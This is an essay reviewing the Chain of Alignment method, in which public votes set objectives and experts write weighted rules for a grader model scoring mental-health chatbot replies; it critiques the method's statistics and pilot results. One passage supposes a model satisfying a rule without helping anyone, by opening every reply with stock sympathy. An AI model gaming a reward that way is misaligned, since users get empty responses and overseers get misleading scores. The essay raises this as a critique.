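# Chain of Alignment: turning public will and expert input into rules for language models

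## Public input and written rules for language models

Chain of Alignment is a method for deciding how a language model should behave on a sensitive topic. People sampled from the public vote on the aims the model should serve, experts write rules they expect to achieve those aims, and a second language model scores responses against the rules. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and its one pilot, on mental health questions in the United States. The seven authors come from Remesh, a company that runs an online platform for large group discussions, the AI & Democracy Foundation, and the universities of Washington, Notre Dame and Liverpool. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in November 2024 and presented it that year at a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

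### How written rules steer a model

Developers commonly shape a chatbot's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The raters' assumptions therefore carry over into the chatbot's behaviour. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which some raters ranking replies about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country. The paper adds that fixing such problems often means collecting new data.

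Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had already trained a model to avoid harmful answers without any human labels for harmlessness. Their method, described in *Constitutional AI*, relied on a short list of written principles called the constitution. Anthropic describes two phases. In the first, the model drafts answers, then criticises and revises them, and the developers fine-tune it on the revisions. In the second, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the better one, and those choices provide the reward that would otherwise come from human preferences.

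Such a document needs less detail than one might think, at least for avoiding obvious harm. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, found that a single principle, roughly to do what is best for humanity, did much to prevent it, though detailed principles gave finer control over particular traits. But a principle this general leaves the model to decide what is best for humanity. As *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes, the model fills in the meaning from its training data, and any slant it picks up there is difficult to spot before release.

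OpenAI's rule-based rewards leave the model much less room. Mu and colleagues split the desired behaviour into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response: it contains a short apology, it refuses the request, it criticises the user's morals. Rules then say which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable for a given kind of request. If the model ought to refuse outright, for example, a refusal without a lecture ranks above a refusal with one. A grader model reads each response and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The training reward is a simple sum:

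total reward = ordinary reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is a number from the grader, such as the probability that the response contains an apology, and each w is a weight that the researchers fit on example responses whose correct ranking they already know. The narrow questions help, but the grader still has to be capable. The largest grader agreed with human labels 94% of the time and the smallest 44%. On a combined score for safety and usefulness, the method reached 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety feedback and 95.8 for a model trained only to be helpful. Most of the method's advantage over human safety feedback seems to come from fewer needless refusals, since the two were about equally safe.

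Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant stakeholders have already deliberated and agreed on a policy, and they leave its design out of scope. In practice, companies mostly write their own rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, including to rank responses. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) credits Anthropic with providing a document that people can read and inspect, but discusses it under the heading of "private" constitutional AI. The company still decides what goes into it. A single rule, such as when a chatbot should stop answering and refer someone to a doctor, applies to every user who asks, and most of them had no part in choosing it.

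OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) that "no single individual, company, or even country should dictate" decisions about how AI behaves. It announced ten grants of $100,000 for prototypes of a democratic process, but did not promise to follow the results. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). One of the ten winners was a team of four who all later co-wrote Chain of Alignment, and both projects rely on the same tool.

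### Collective dialogues and the votes nobody cast

A collective dialogue is a moderated online exchange in which many people answer open questions and vote on one another's answers. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes how the United Nations has run such dialogues on Remesh since 2020 as part of its peacebuilding work.

The moderator starts a session by sending text, images or video that explain the topic, then asks an open question, and each participant writes one answer. The platform then shows each participant a random selection of other people's answers, sometimes one at a time to ask whether they agree, and sometimes in pairs to ask which they prefer. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, contrast this deliberately random selection with forums such as Reddit, where popular posts get seen more and so collect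 more votes. After a few minutes the round closes. Participants learn what share of the group agrees with them and see a range of other views, and the moderator can follow up on anything surprising. A typical live session lasts about an hour and covers about 30 rounds. People can also take part in their own time, but they then miss the live results. Participants don't talk to each other directly in either format.

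When hundreds of people write answers, each person can vote on only a few of them. In the Chain of Alignment pilot, the first dialogue had around 300 participants and produced more than 1,000 statements, and about ten participants voted on each statement. A statistical model estimated the remaining votes, about 29 out of every 30.

The basic model is STUMP, from Konya, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*. It represents each participant and each statement as a list of numbers. A statement's numbers come from running its text through a language model, so statements with similar meanings get similar numbers. A participant's numbers come from the votes they cast. The predicted probability that a participant agrees with a statement is σ(u·t), where u is the participant's list and t is the statement's. The product u·t is large when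 the two lists point the same way, and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. For example, the model will probably predict that someone who has approved two statements about citing medical sources will agree with a third.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) repeats a report that the predictions are right 75 to 80% of the time. Predictions can be this accurate on individual votes and still produce large errors in the totals. In *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a model gets three quarters of the hidden votes right but lowers a statement's approval from 80% to 40%. They then tested several methods on 14 real consultations, three of them from Remesh. STUMP best balanced accuracy and faithfulness, but no method kept at least 95%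 of statements' approval rates within a statistically plausible range on any consultation. The best method's predicted approval was off by an average of about 22 percentage points in the demographic group it got most wrong on each statement.

Some of that gap is probably noise. One of the Remesh consultations has only 7,547 votes across 1,296 statements, so there are few votes to check each prediction against. Lequeu and colleagues also ran STUMP without the component that adapts it to the question under discussion. Still, errors in the worst-predicted group are awkward for this line of work because of how it defines agreement.

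### Bridging support

Konya and his co-authors want statements that appeal across a divided public, so they rank them by bridging support, which is the level of support in the demographic group that likes a statement least. If three groups back a statement at 72%, 60% and 55%, its bridging support is 55%. A statement with 90%, 88% and 40% has a higher average but ranks lower, because its bridging support is only 40%.

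In a dialogue about vaccine information, two answers each had 55% agreement overall but differed in bridging support. One proposed giving people all the available information and referring them to the CDC, the US public health agency. Agreement with it ranged from 46% among the youngest participants to 63% among the oldest. The other proposed saying openly that there is a debate and laying out the arguments. It ranks higher on bridging support because at least 51% of every age, sex and religious group agreed with it.

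The minimum ignores how large each group is, and the least agreeable group alone determines the result. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* and propose a softer version, a weighted average in which each group's weight is e^(α(b − a)) × s^β, where a is the group's own agreement, b is the lowest agreement in any group, and s is the group's share of the population. Setting α to 0 and β to 1 gives ordinary overall agreement. With β at 0, raising α shifts the weight toward the least agreeable group until only the minimum is left. For the groups at 72%, 60% and 55%, an α of 10 and a β of 0 give about 58%. They treat the right choice as an open question and used the plain minimum in their own runs.

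Because of the missing votes, that minimum can depend on the model's guesses about a small group. Hispanic participants made up about 6% of the Chain of Alignment sample. Ten random votes on a statement would include, on average, fewer than one of theirs, so the figure for that group is almost entirely the model's guess. The harm is limited because the guesses only help select material for a first draft. When the public later votes on the finished text, each participant votes on every item and the researchers count the votes.

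### The 2023 forerunner

The OpenAI grant paid for a first full trial of these tools, in which the public helped write policies for AI assistants. Konya, Schirch and colleagues worked in five steps:

1. A collective dialogue with 250 to 300 people drew out their views on the topic.
2. A pipeline built on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, turned the answers with the highest bridging support into draft clauses, and the organisers assembled a first policy from them.
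3. Experts revised the policy.
4. A second dialogue of similar size gave feedback on it, along with reasons for and against.
5. A third dialogue, with 1,000 people, voted on each clause and on the whole.

In step 2 the pipeline scored each clause by how well the answers justified it. For a clause about linking to reputable medical sources, the closest matching answer had 60% bridging support, and GPT-4 gave a rating of 0.8 for how strongly that answer implied the clause, so the clause scored 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The organisers picked 7 to 15 of the 30 to 40 clauses that a run usually produced.

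Chain of Alignment reports three runs of its process in the United States. Each run took about two weeks, and recruiting participants cost around $10,000 per run, while a citizens' assembly can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

| Topic | Participants | Recruitment cost | Overall support | Bridging support | Least supportive group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1,500 | $12,000 | 75% | 70% | Four groups tied, among them women and the non-religious |
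| Wars and conflicts | 1,600 | $9,651 | 81% | 75% | Religious people who are not Christian |
| Vaccine information | 1,600 | $9,544 | 78% | 72% | Republicans |

The 72% support among Republicans is striking for rules about vaccines. Support for single clauses varied more, from 63% to 95%. One of the least popular clauses came from the doctors' objection that the draft never defined a "trusted source". The organisers added a ranking, with medical societies' guidelines at the top and individual doctors' opinions at the bottom, and 64% of the public supported it. A plain reminder that the AI is not a doctor got 81%. Two clauses don't prove much, but people may find it harder to endorse a technical instruction than a simple one.

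The overall support figures are probably somewhat high. Participants came through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and they were keener on AI than the country as a whole. Only 26% of those who voted on the medical policy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52% in a national Pew Research Center survey. Among the concerned participants, 54% supported the policy, compared with 87% of the excited ones. Chain of Alignment estimates that true support could be as much as 10% lower than measured. The policy's 70% bridging support is the lowest level of support in any group when participants are divided by age, gender, religion, race, education or party. The paper did not include attitude to AI in this calculation; doing so would have lowered the figure to 54%.

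Konya, Schirch and colleagues acknowledge eight other weaknesses, including the short time for teaching people about an issue, the difficulty of reaching people who are rarely online, and the lack of any objective test of whether a policy is good. The language also tends to be too loose for a policy that someone has to implement.

Two of the eight problems are more fundamental. The first is that the result depends heavily on the organisers, who choose the educational material, the questions, the clauses that survive into the first draft and the edits that follow from feedback. They also chose the experts, through their personal networks. A careless or biased team could skew the result at any of these points, and the final vote would reveal this only if the public noticed and objected. "Chain of Alignment" suggests standard procedures and more transparency.

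The process also focuses on consensus. It looks for what nearly everyone can accept and has no direct way to handle a question on which people disagree but a developer has to choose. According to OpenAI's account of the grant programme, every session run by this team included a small group who felt strongly that it was wrong to restrict what AI assistants may answer, whatever the topic, and the majority outvoted them each time. If those people are spread thinly across ages, religions and parties, their objections will barely affect bridging support.

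## Asking the public for aims: the argument and the vote

A vote on a chatbot's answers or on a policy clause shows how many people approve but not why. Konya and colleagues think much of the disagreement in such votes is about facts, and they designed Chain of Alignment around that idea.

Chain of Alignment gives the example of Alice, a member of the public rating a chatbot's answers to someone in a health crisis. Alice wants the user to survive, so she prefers whichever answer she predicts will improve the user's odds. But she has no medical training, she may be missing context, and well-meant advice can backfire in ways she doesn't foresee. If she predicts wrongly, she votes against what she wants. Her vote can also exaggerate how much she disagrees with other people. Suppose her neighbour Ben wants the user to survive just as much but expects a different answer to help. Their votes will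 differ even though they have the same aim.

Chain of Alignment uses the term "normative-empirical conflation" for a single vote that merges a judgment about what should happen with a prediction about what will happen. Votes on behaviour rules still do this. Someone who supports a rule that the chatbot must always give a hotline number is also predicting that the number will do some good.

The target is public will, which Konya and colleagues had defined a year earlier. They started from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who defined the will as the last appetite or aversion before a person acts, and widened this to a person's final, considered judgments about all possible futures. Under that definition, a vote on an answer can reveal someone's will only through their predictions about the futures that answer would lead to.

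### The formula

The argument has a simple mathematical form. A person's approval of an action is the sum, over all possible futures, of how much they want that future times how far they think the action changes its probability:

φ(h, a) = Σ φ(h, f) × Δp(f | a), summed over futures f

Here h is the person, a is the action (such as giving a particular answer), and Δp is the person's own estimate of the change in probability. Say Alice values the user's survival at 1 and death at 0, and thinks an answer raises the chance of survival from 80% to 90%. Her approval is 1 × 0.10 + 0 × (−0.10) = 0.10. If the answer really lowers the chance to 75%, her approval should have been −0.05. A developer who averages thousands of approvals also averages the mistakes in them, and a bigger sample won't correct a mistake that most people make.

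Ideally, the developer would ask everyone how much they want each possible future, combine the answers, and then apply the best available predictions. Nobody can go through every possible future, so objectives stand in for them. A future either achieves an objective or doesn't, and the value of a future is roughly the total value of the objectives it achieves. The formula for the public as a whole, H, then becomes:

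φ(H, a) ≈ Σ φ(H, j) × Δp*(j | a), summed over objectives j

The public supplies the first factor, how much it wants each objective. Experts supply the second, their best estimate of how much the action changes the chance of achieving that objective, so Alice no longer has to guess which answer saves lives.

This version adds up the values of objectives as if they were independent, although reassurance, for example, may be worth a lot when it is true and very little when it is false. It also doesn't specify how to combine many people's wishes into one. The derivation uses a plain sum as an example, and the earlier paper on public will leaves the method open. People also care about more than outcomes. They may not want a chatbot to lie to a patient, for instance, even if the lie would help. Konya and his co-authors therefore add a separate term for values, which apply to the action itself whatever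 it leads to, so that the public also gets some say over the means.

### Older versions of the idea

Political theorists have long proposed similar divisions of labour. Moore (2020), in *Three Models of Democratic Expertise*, quotes the philosopher John Dewey's 1927 remark that the wearer of a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to fix it.

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a form of government with the slogan "vote values, but bet beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and betting markets would estimate which policies raise it. For each proposal, traders would bet separately on welfare if it passes and if it doesn't, and the organisers would call off the bets whose condition wasn't met. The difference between the two estimates is much like the second factor in the formula. A proposal would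 become law if estimated welfare were clearly higher with it than without it.

Hanson doesn't want to put experts in charge, because they might serve their own interests and would soon stop being the relevant experts. He expects similar problems from giving them an official advisory role, which is roughly the role they have in Chain of Alignment. Speculators lose money when they predict badly, but the pilot's experts faced no comparable penalty.

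The philosopher Thomas Christiano takes a more similar view in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015). He argues that citizens are "in the driver's seat" if they choose society's aims and everyone else in the system faithfully pursues them. Citizens have jobs and families, so they can't study every policy. But they also can't leave the choice of aims to specialists, because people disagree deeply about basic values and there is no publicly accepted expertise in them. Christiano requires that the aims be reasonably definite and that citizens decide the trade-offs when aims conflict.

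So he gives citizens the choice of aims partly because they disagree about them. Chain of Alignment looks for aims on which they agree.

### How the pilot chose its objectives

The pilot covered three kinds of conversation, which the researchers separated by risk after interviewing mental health experts:

- informational questions, along with passing moods and other matters that don't meet the criteria for a diagnosis
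- non-urgent requests for advice from people whose problems barely affect their ability to function safely
- high-risk conversations, in which someone is in imminent danger or is struggling badly with daily life

They ran the same procedure for each, with about 600 members of the public split between two collective dialogues.

In the first dialogue, about 300 people learned about that type of conversation from examples, shared relevant experiences and considered what makes it tricky. They then wrote down good outcomes a chatbot should bring about, bad outcomes it should avoid, and values it should respect. A series of GPT-4 prompts condensed the statements with bridging support above roughly 50% into draft objectives. About seven mental health professionals revised the drafts in a video workshop lasting one to two hours, to make the objectives clear enough to work with while keeping them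 consistent with what participants had said.

In the second dialogue, about 300 people voted on the revised objectives, first as a whole set, then one by one, and then as a whole set again. They also ranked the good outcomes, the bad outcomes and the values, each in a separate list. A voter's first choice scored 1, their last choice scored 0, and the rest were evenly spaced in between, so second place in a list of five scored 0.75. An objective's preference score was its average across voters.

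The researchers kept objectives with more than 75% support overall and more than 66% bridging support, and ranked them by preference score. Each domain ended up with good outcomes, bad outcomes and values, five to seven of each. One good outcome for high-risk conversations is "The user avoids impulsive actions". A bad outcome for informational ones is "The user develops harmful stereotypes or stigmas about mental health". The values include compassion, defined as showing care and concern for the user's well-being and emotional state.

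Overall support for the three sets ranged from 96% to 98%, and bridging support from 92% to 96%. These figures come from the second vote on the whole set, after participants had considered every item. In the 2023 process, support for a policy rose each time the researchers asked again after a clause-by-clause review, so support here might have been a little lower without the review. Participants also voted before the researchers removed the weak objectives, so nobody voted on the final sets as wholes. That probably matters little, since removing unpopular items should not make a set less popular. In a footnote, Konya and colleagues call the two thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

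A more obvious worry is that the sample, as in 2023, was far keener on AI than the public. Only 19% of participants were more concerned than excited, against 52% in Pew's survey. But the skew should matter less this time, because the groups used to calculate bridging support included ones divided by excitement about AI, and support was at least 92% in every group. Reweighting those groups to match Pew's figures therefore couldn't bring overall support below 92%.

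That holds only if the group figures are accurate, and the concerned group was small. It made up 19% of a 300-person dialogue, or 57 people. A result of 92% from 57 people has a margin of error of about 7 points, while the paper reports a margin of 3 points for bridging support. Even 85% would be high, though.

### Comparing 96% with 76%

Konya and colleagues contrast their result with 76% support for a mental health policy from the 2023 process, and suspect that separating aims from predictions explains the difference. But none of the three 2023 policies was about mental health. The 76% matches one clause of the medical advice policy, which required an AI assistant to respond kindly in a crisis, suggest a counsellor, therapist or helpline, and give current contact details for crisis hotlines. The new figure is for a whole set of at least 15 objectives.

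The mismatch doesn't make the new method look better than it should. The medical policy as a whole got 75%, so comparing whole with whole leaves a gap of more than 20 points. The cause of this gap is much harder to identify.

The 2023 results varied considerably between runs, even when the content barely changed. All three policies included a clause calling for regular updates to the guidelines. According to the 2023 appendix by Konya and colleagues, that clause got 74% support in the medical run, 88% in the vaccine run and 92% in the run on wars and conflicts. Something about the medical run, whether the people, the topic or the wording, seems to have lowered support for all its clauses. None got more than 81%, and the one on mental health was the fourth most popular of 11.

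The ballot options may also explain some of the gap. Voters on the medical policy could answer "Unsure", and about 13% did, roughly as many as voted no. Among those who took a side, support was about 86%. Chain of Alignment doesn't say whether its ballot offered "Unsure" as an option.

Concrete instructions could also be very popular in 2023. Of the 38 clauses in the three policies, seven reached 90% or more:

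| Clause | Policy | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that the AI is not human and can't reliably give personal medical advice | Vaccines | 95% |
| Always suggest consulting a medical professional | Vaccines | 94% |
| Protect the privacy of people involved in a conflict | Wars and conflicts | 94% |
| Be open about sources and link to them | Vaccines | 92% |
| Update the guidelines regularly | Wars and conflicts | 92% |
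| Don't produce material that mimics credible news or evidence | Wars and conflicts | 91% |
| Don't help with violence | Wars and conflicts | 90% |

All of these clauses except the one about updates specify what a model should do, and voters have to predict something about their effects to judge them. Voters can evidently still agree almost unanimously when a clause mixes aims with predictions.

### Agreement that leaves the hard choices open

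A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that the new objectives are easier to accept because they commit people to less. *Expertise, Policy-making and Democracy* (Christensen, Holst and Molander, 2022) notes, in a discussion of political legitimacy, that people often agree on principles without agreeing on how to interpret them. Hardly anyone wants a person in crisis to act on impulse, for example, but agreement is harder when one objective conflicts with another.

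A voter can support two objectives without considering which should take priority when they conflict. In the non-urgent domain, one objective is that the user "feels validated and reassured leading to increased confidence and hopefulness". Another is to avoid the user developing "a clinically inaccurate perception of mental health". Suppose someone has watched some videos, decided that they have bipolar disorder, and feels relieved to finally have an explanation. Accepting the diagnosis would serve the first objective, at least for now, while questioning it would serve the second.

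The ranking might have helped, but participants ranked good outcomes only against other good outcomes and bad ones only against other bad ones. The score that the researchers later computed also leaves out the ranking and treats every objective as having full public support. The formula can include the public's weights, so this is a shortcoming of the pilot more than of the theory. Still, the pilot doesn't meet Christiano's condition that citizens settle the trade-offs.

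Konya and his co-authors could reply that they never expected objectives to settle everything. They say that agreeing on objectives is easier than agreeing on policies, and they want experts to deal with what remains. That works if the remaining questions are factual. In the bipolar example, one such question is whether challenging a self-diagnosis puts people off seeking treatment, and a psychiatrist will know more about that than Alice. But a psychiatrist has no special authority over how much comfort to give up for how much accuracy, because that isn't a factual question.

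The pilot can't show how much of the 96% comes from separating aims from predictions and how much from abstraction. The researchers could test this by having the same people vote on both the objectives and the experts' rules. If support for the rules were much lower, they could ask objectors whether they doubted that a rule would work or disliked what it would achieve.

### Aims that never reach the ballot

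High support also depends on which statements reach the vote. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared several ways of choosing a few statements from a large dialogue, using Remesh data from discussions of protest among samples of the US public. Selecting by bridging support was the best way to find a statement that every political group accepts, as it is designed to do. It also represented people better than picking the most popular statements. But compared with methods based on proportional representation, it usually left more people who agreed with none of the chosen statements.

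The proportional methods aim to guarantee minorities some representation. If five statements are chosen for 300 people, any 60 of them who share support for some statement must include at least one person who agrees with something on the final list. Bridging support doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a fifth of participants wanted a chatbot to offer to pray with religious users. To pass the pilot's cut-off, that aim would also need the support of about half of the non-religious participants. If it fell short, the final vote wouldn't reveal the omission, because people can vote only on the aims they are shown.

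The loss in the pilot may have been small. Hafid and colleagues found that bridging did much better on questions where most statements were widely popular, and mental health advice is probably more like those questions than protest is. The pilot also let through every statement above the cut-off, whereas the comparison focused on short lists. The comparison's results come from replaying old dialogues, so a live one might go differently. Even so, they suggest using a proportional method to fill the ballot and bridging support only to decide what to keep.

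### Can aims and predictions be separated?

Alice's case is unusually clear because nearly everyone values survival for its own sake. Many of the pilot's objectives are different. Avoiding impulsive actions, for example, is desirable mainly because such actions tend to end badly, which is a prediction. The objective about feeling validated includes the causal claim that validation leads to confidence and hope. A voter who wants users to be confident but thinks validation makes some anxious people worse has no way to express this.

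The political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959) raised the general objection in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*. He imagines an administrator responsible for inflation policy who first ranks the relevant values, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, and then rates policies by how well they serve them. Lindblom rejects this as a model for making policy. In his alternative, according to the University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, choosing goals and analysing policies are "closely intertwined".

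He also thought that people can often agree on what to do while disagreeing about why, according to Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*. This nearly reverses the claim that objectives are easier to agree on than policies. The 2023 votes give Lindblom's view some support, since the 94% who wanted vaccine questions referred to a medical professional probably included people with very different opinions of vaccines.

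The experts' half of the work involves value judgments too. Moore points out that in messy policy problems, people's values affect which evidence they select and how they weigh it. Anyone who relies on an uncertain claim also has to consider which mistake would be worse, a problem that philosophers call inductive risk. An expert who fears missing a suicidal user may endorse a cautious rule on little evidence, while one who fears driving people away will want more. Christensen and colleagues describe the same problem in government, where an agency that parliament asked for technical advice can end up deciding how to distribute risks.

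These objections show that aims and predictions can't be cleanly separated, but the method doesn't need them to be. Alice is still more likely than a psychiatrist to be wrong about which answer helps, even if her aims contain some predictions and the psychiatrist's predictions contain some values. The public can also vote down an objective that the experts have distorted, and can use the list of values to restrict the means.

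Christiano once thought it was enough in such an arrangement for experts to pursue the citizens' aims, whether or not the citizens could tell. A colleague's criticism persuaded him that citizens also need reasonable grounds to believe the experts are doing this, and a way to respond when they aren't. Citizens don't have to understand the science for that, because rival experts have reasons to expose bad work and citizens can notice when those experts object. In the pilot, the public's part ended with the vote on the objectives, so the public never saw the rules that the experts wrote to achieve them.

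## Asking experts for rules: the method and its test

Seven mental health experts wrote those rules with help from GPT-4. For some drafts, the experts explained why particular chatbot responses served or undermined the objectives, and GPT-4 turned the explanations into rules. The experts also proposed rules directly, after rating some responses to get them thinking about the topic. They and the researchers then merged and trimmed the drafts until each of the three domains had 9 to 27 rules.

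The rules are much more specific than the objectives. For high-risk conversations, the objective "The user avoids impulsive actions" led to the rule "Avoid offering unsolicited advice on personal decisions", with "You should just break up with your partner" as an example of what not to write. For non-urgent conversations, the public wanted chatbots to avoid giving users a clinically inaccurate picture of mental health. One rule for this is "Never tell a user that a recommendation 'will' improve their symptom(s)". The chatbot can instead write that many people have found the recommendation helpful but results vary.

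### Rating the rules against the objectives

Several experts then judged whether following each rule would help, hurt or make no difference to each objective in its domain. Rule-objective alignment is the share of experts who say the rule helps the objective minus the share who say it hurts. If five of seven experts say a rule helps, one says it hurts and one sees no effect, the score is 5/7 − 1/7 = 4/7, or 0.57. A rule's overall score is its average over all the objectives in the domain. These averages ranged from 0.13 to 0.65, with a mean of 0.35.

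A rule can get a low average even if every expert expects it to help, because the average covers all of a domain's objectives, and each domain has at least 15. With 15 objectives, a rule that every expert expects to help with five and not affect the other ten gets 0.33. A rule expected to help with only one gets 0.07, however vital that objective is.

The measure also ignores the size of the effect. In the mathematical derivation by Konya and colleagues, a rule's weight is how much following it changes the chance of achieving an objective, but the experts in the pilot gave only the direction of the change. So a rule scores higher if all seven experts expect it to help slightly than if six expect it to save lives and the seventh thinks it is harmful.

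The simple question kept the work manageable, but rating 27 rules against 15 objectives still takes 405 judgments per expert. To limit this work, the researchers also capped the number of rules, and they acknowledge that they chose the cap themselves.

### Turning the rules into a score

The grader model, GPT-4o, reads a response and rates how well it follows each rule on a five-point scale from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it). The rule-based reward is a weighted average of these ratings:

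reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Each s is the grader's rating for one rule, and each w is that rule's average alignment with the objectives. Suppose three rules have weights of 0.65, 0.35 and 0.13, and a response scores 1, 0.5 and −1 on them. The weighted sum is 0.65 + 0.175 − 0.13 = 0.695, and dividing by the total weight of 1.13 gives 0.62. Without weights, the average would be 0.17. Breaking the third rule lowers the weighted score only slightly because the experts expected that rule to do little for the objectives.

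An average can hide a serious failure behind many small successes. A response that follows nine equally weighted rules and breaks a tenth scores 0.8, even if the tenth was about getting someone emergency help. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter scheme, VERA-MH, for conversations about suicide. It rates chatbots on five aspects of safety, and a single seriously harmful behaviour on any aspect gives the chatbot the worst rating for that aspect.

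Averaging also settles conflicts between objectives without using the public's ranking of them. For example, a rule might require the chatbot to affirm whatever users believe about their condition. The experts might give it 0.8 for making users feel reassured and −0.4 for accuracy. With equal weights the average is 0.2, so the reward favours following the rule. If the public cared three times as much about accuracy, the weighted average would be (0.8 − 1.2)/4 = −0.1, and following the rule would do more harm than good. Konya and colleagues leave ways of handling conflicting wishes to future work.

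The formula also assumes that each rule has the same effect regardless of which other rules the response follows, which is doubtful. Step-by-step instructions for a relaxation exercise may help someone if the chatbot has acknowledged their distress, but annoy them if it hasn't. The researchers suggest learning such interactions from a larger set of expert-rated responses, much as Mu and colleagues fitted the weights in their rule-based rewards.

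### The test on 65 responses

To test the reward, the researchers had several mental health experts rate how well each of 65 chatbot responses served the objectives, then averaged the ratings for each response. The correlation between the reward and these averages was 0.841, where 1 would mean that the two rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 that they have no linear relationship. The standard formula for 65 responses gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.90, which isn't in the paper, and even the lower end is a strong correlation.

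The other main result is an AUC of 0.964. This means that, given one randomly chosen response that the experts rated positively and one that they rated negatively, the reward scores the positively rated one higher about 96% of the time. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time. AUC measures only ranking, so a developer who wanted to block bad responses would still have to choose a cutoff score.

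The difficulty of the test is hard to judge. If many responses were obviously good or bad, almost any competent grader would have done well. Konya and colleagues mention an alternative in which a model judges responses directly against the objectives, without rules, but they didn't test it. Without that comparison, the results can't show that the rules make the scores more accurate. Rules do have another advantage, since people can read and object to them.

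The weights had almost no effect. When the researchers counted every rule equally, the correlation fell only to 0.833, a difference far too small to be meaningful with 65 responses. They had expected a small effect because every rule had positive alignment. The experts' ratings could still help catch a harmful rule, but the pilot had no harmful rules.

Experts said whether they personally supported each rule before rating it against the objectives, and afterwards they said how important it was. In an appendix, the researchers compared these answers with the rule's usefulness, meaning how closely its contribution to the reward tracked the experts' ratings of responses. Averaged over the three domains, usefulness had a correlation of −0.17 with initial support, 0.23 with rule-objective alignment and 0.29 with importance. Perhaps experts judge rules better once they have thought through the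 objectives. But no domain had more than 27 rules, so correlations this small could easily be due to chance, and for high-risk conversations the correlation between alignment and usefulness was only 0.006.

These figures all measure agreement with experts' opinions. The researchers didn't check whether users who received high-scoring responses did any better. They also didn't train a model on the reward, so they couldn't see whether it would learn to satisfy the rules without helping anyone. For example, one rule requires the chatbot to acknowledge distress immediately, and a model could satisfy it by opening every reply with the same expression of sympathy.

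Konya and colleagues propose using the reward to train models, to block poor responses as they occur and to check models before release. Live use would first require sorting each conversation into the right domain, and they didn't measure how well a model does this. For example, a model could apply the rules for informational queries to a suicidal person who asks a factual question about a drug.

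### Experts who disagree

The test treats the average expert rating as the right answer, but the paper doesn't report how closely the experts' ratings of the 65 responses agreed, or whether these experts had helped write the rules. If they had, the reward might match their ratings partly because both reflect the same professional habits.

Mental health experts can disagree sharply. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses on eight five-point scales after a 90-minute calibration session. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. They disagreed more about suicide and self-harm than about ADHD.

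They agreed least on whether a response kept to appropriate boundaries. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 out of 5, because hardly any reminded users that they were talking to an AI. Another was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that matches no expert's judgment.

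Written rules can probably solve part of this problem. If a rule required the chatbot to remind users that it is an AI, the two psychiatrists would easily agree on whether a response followed it. They would still disagree about whether the rule is good. In Chain of Alignment, that disagreement would appear when experts rate the rule against the objectives, so the researchers could see and discuss it before averaging the ratings.

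The clinicians in the VERA-MH study agreed much better, at 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They filled in a form with 30 items about specific behaviours, but they also worked for the same company, trained together and received feedback along the way, so their agreement can't be attributed to the form alone. When two of them disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

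### Models in place of experts

Experts are scarce and expensive, so Konya and colleagues also tested whether a model could predict which rules would help which objectives. GPT-4 matched the human experts' judgments about as well as a single expert did, but not as well as several experts combined. More capable models did better, and the researchers thought the next generation might outperform the combined experts. Far more capable models have since replaced the ones they tested in 2024. But studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly examine the grader's job, which is to judge whether a response meets clinicians' standards.

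Several studies build on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations with criteria that physicians wrote for each case. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of these conversations for Japan and compared nine grader set-ups with physicians' verdicts on 997 criteria. The graders' agreement with the physicians ranged from 0.795 to 0.851, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.756 between two physicians working independently.

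That doesn't mean the models are better judges than physicians. The researchers compared the models' grades with final verdicts, after the physicians' disagreements had been resolved, and a settled verdict is easier to agree with than one person's idiosyncratic judgment. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) gives the same caution about a study of emotional support, in which two experts agreed with each other at only 0.40 on the quality that was hardest to judge, while two models agreed with the experts' average at 0.63 and 0.65.

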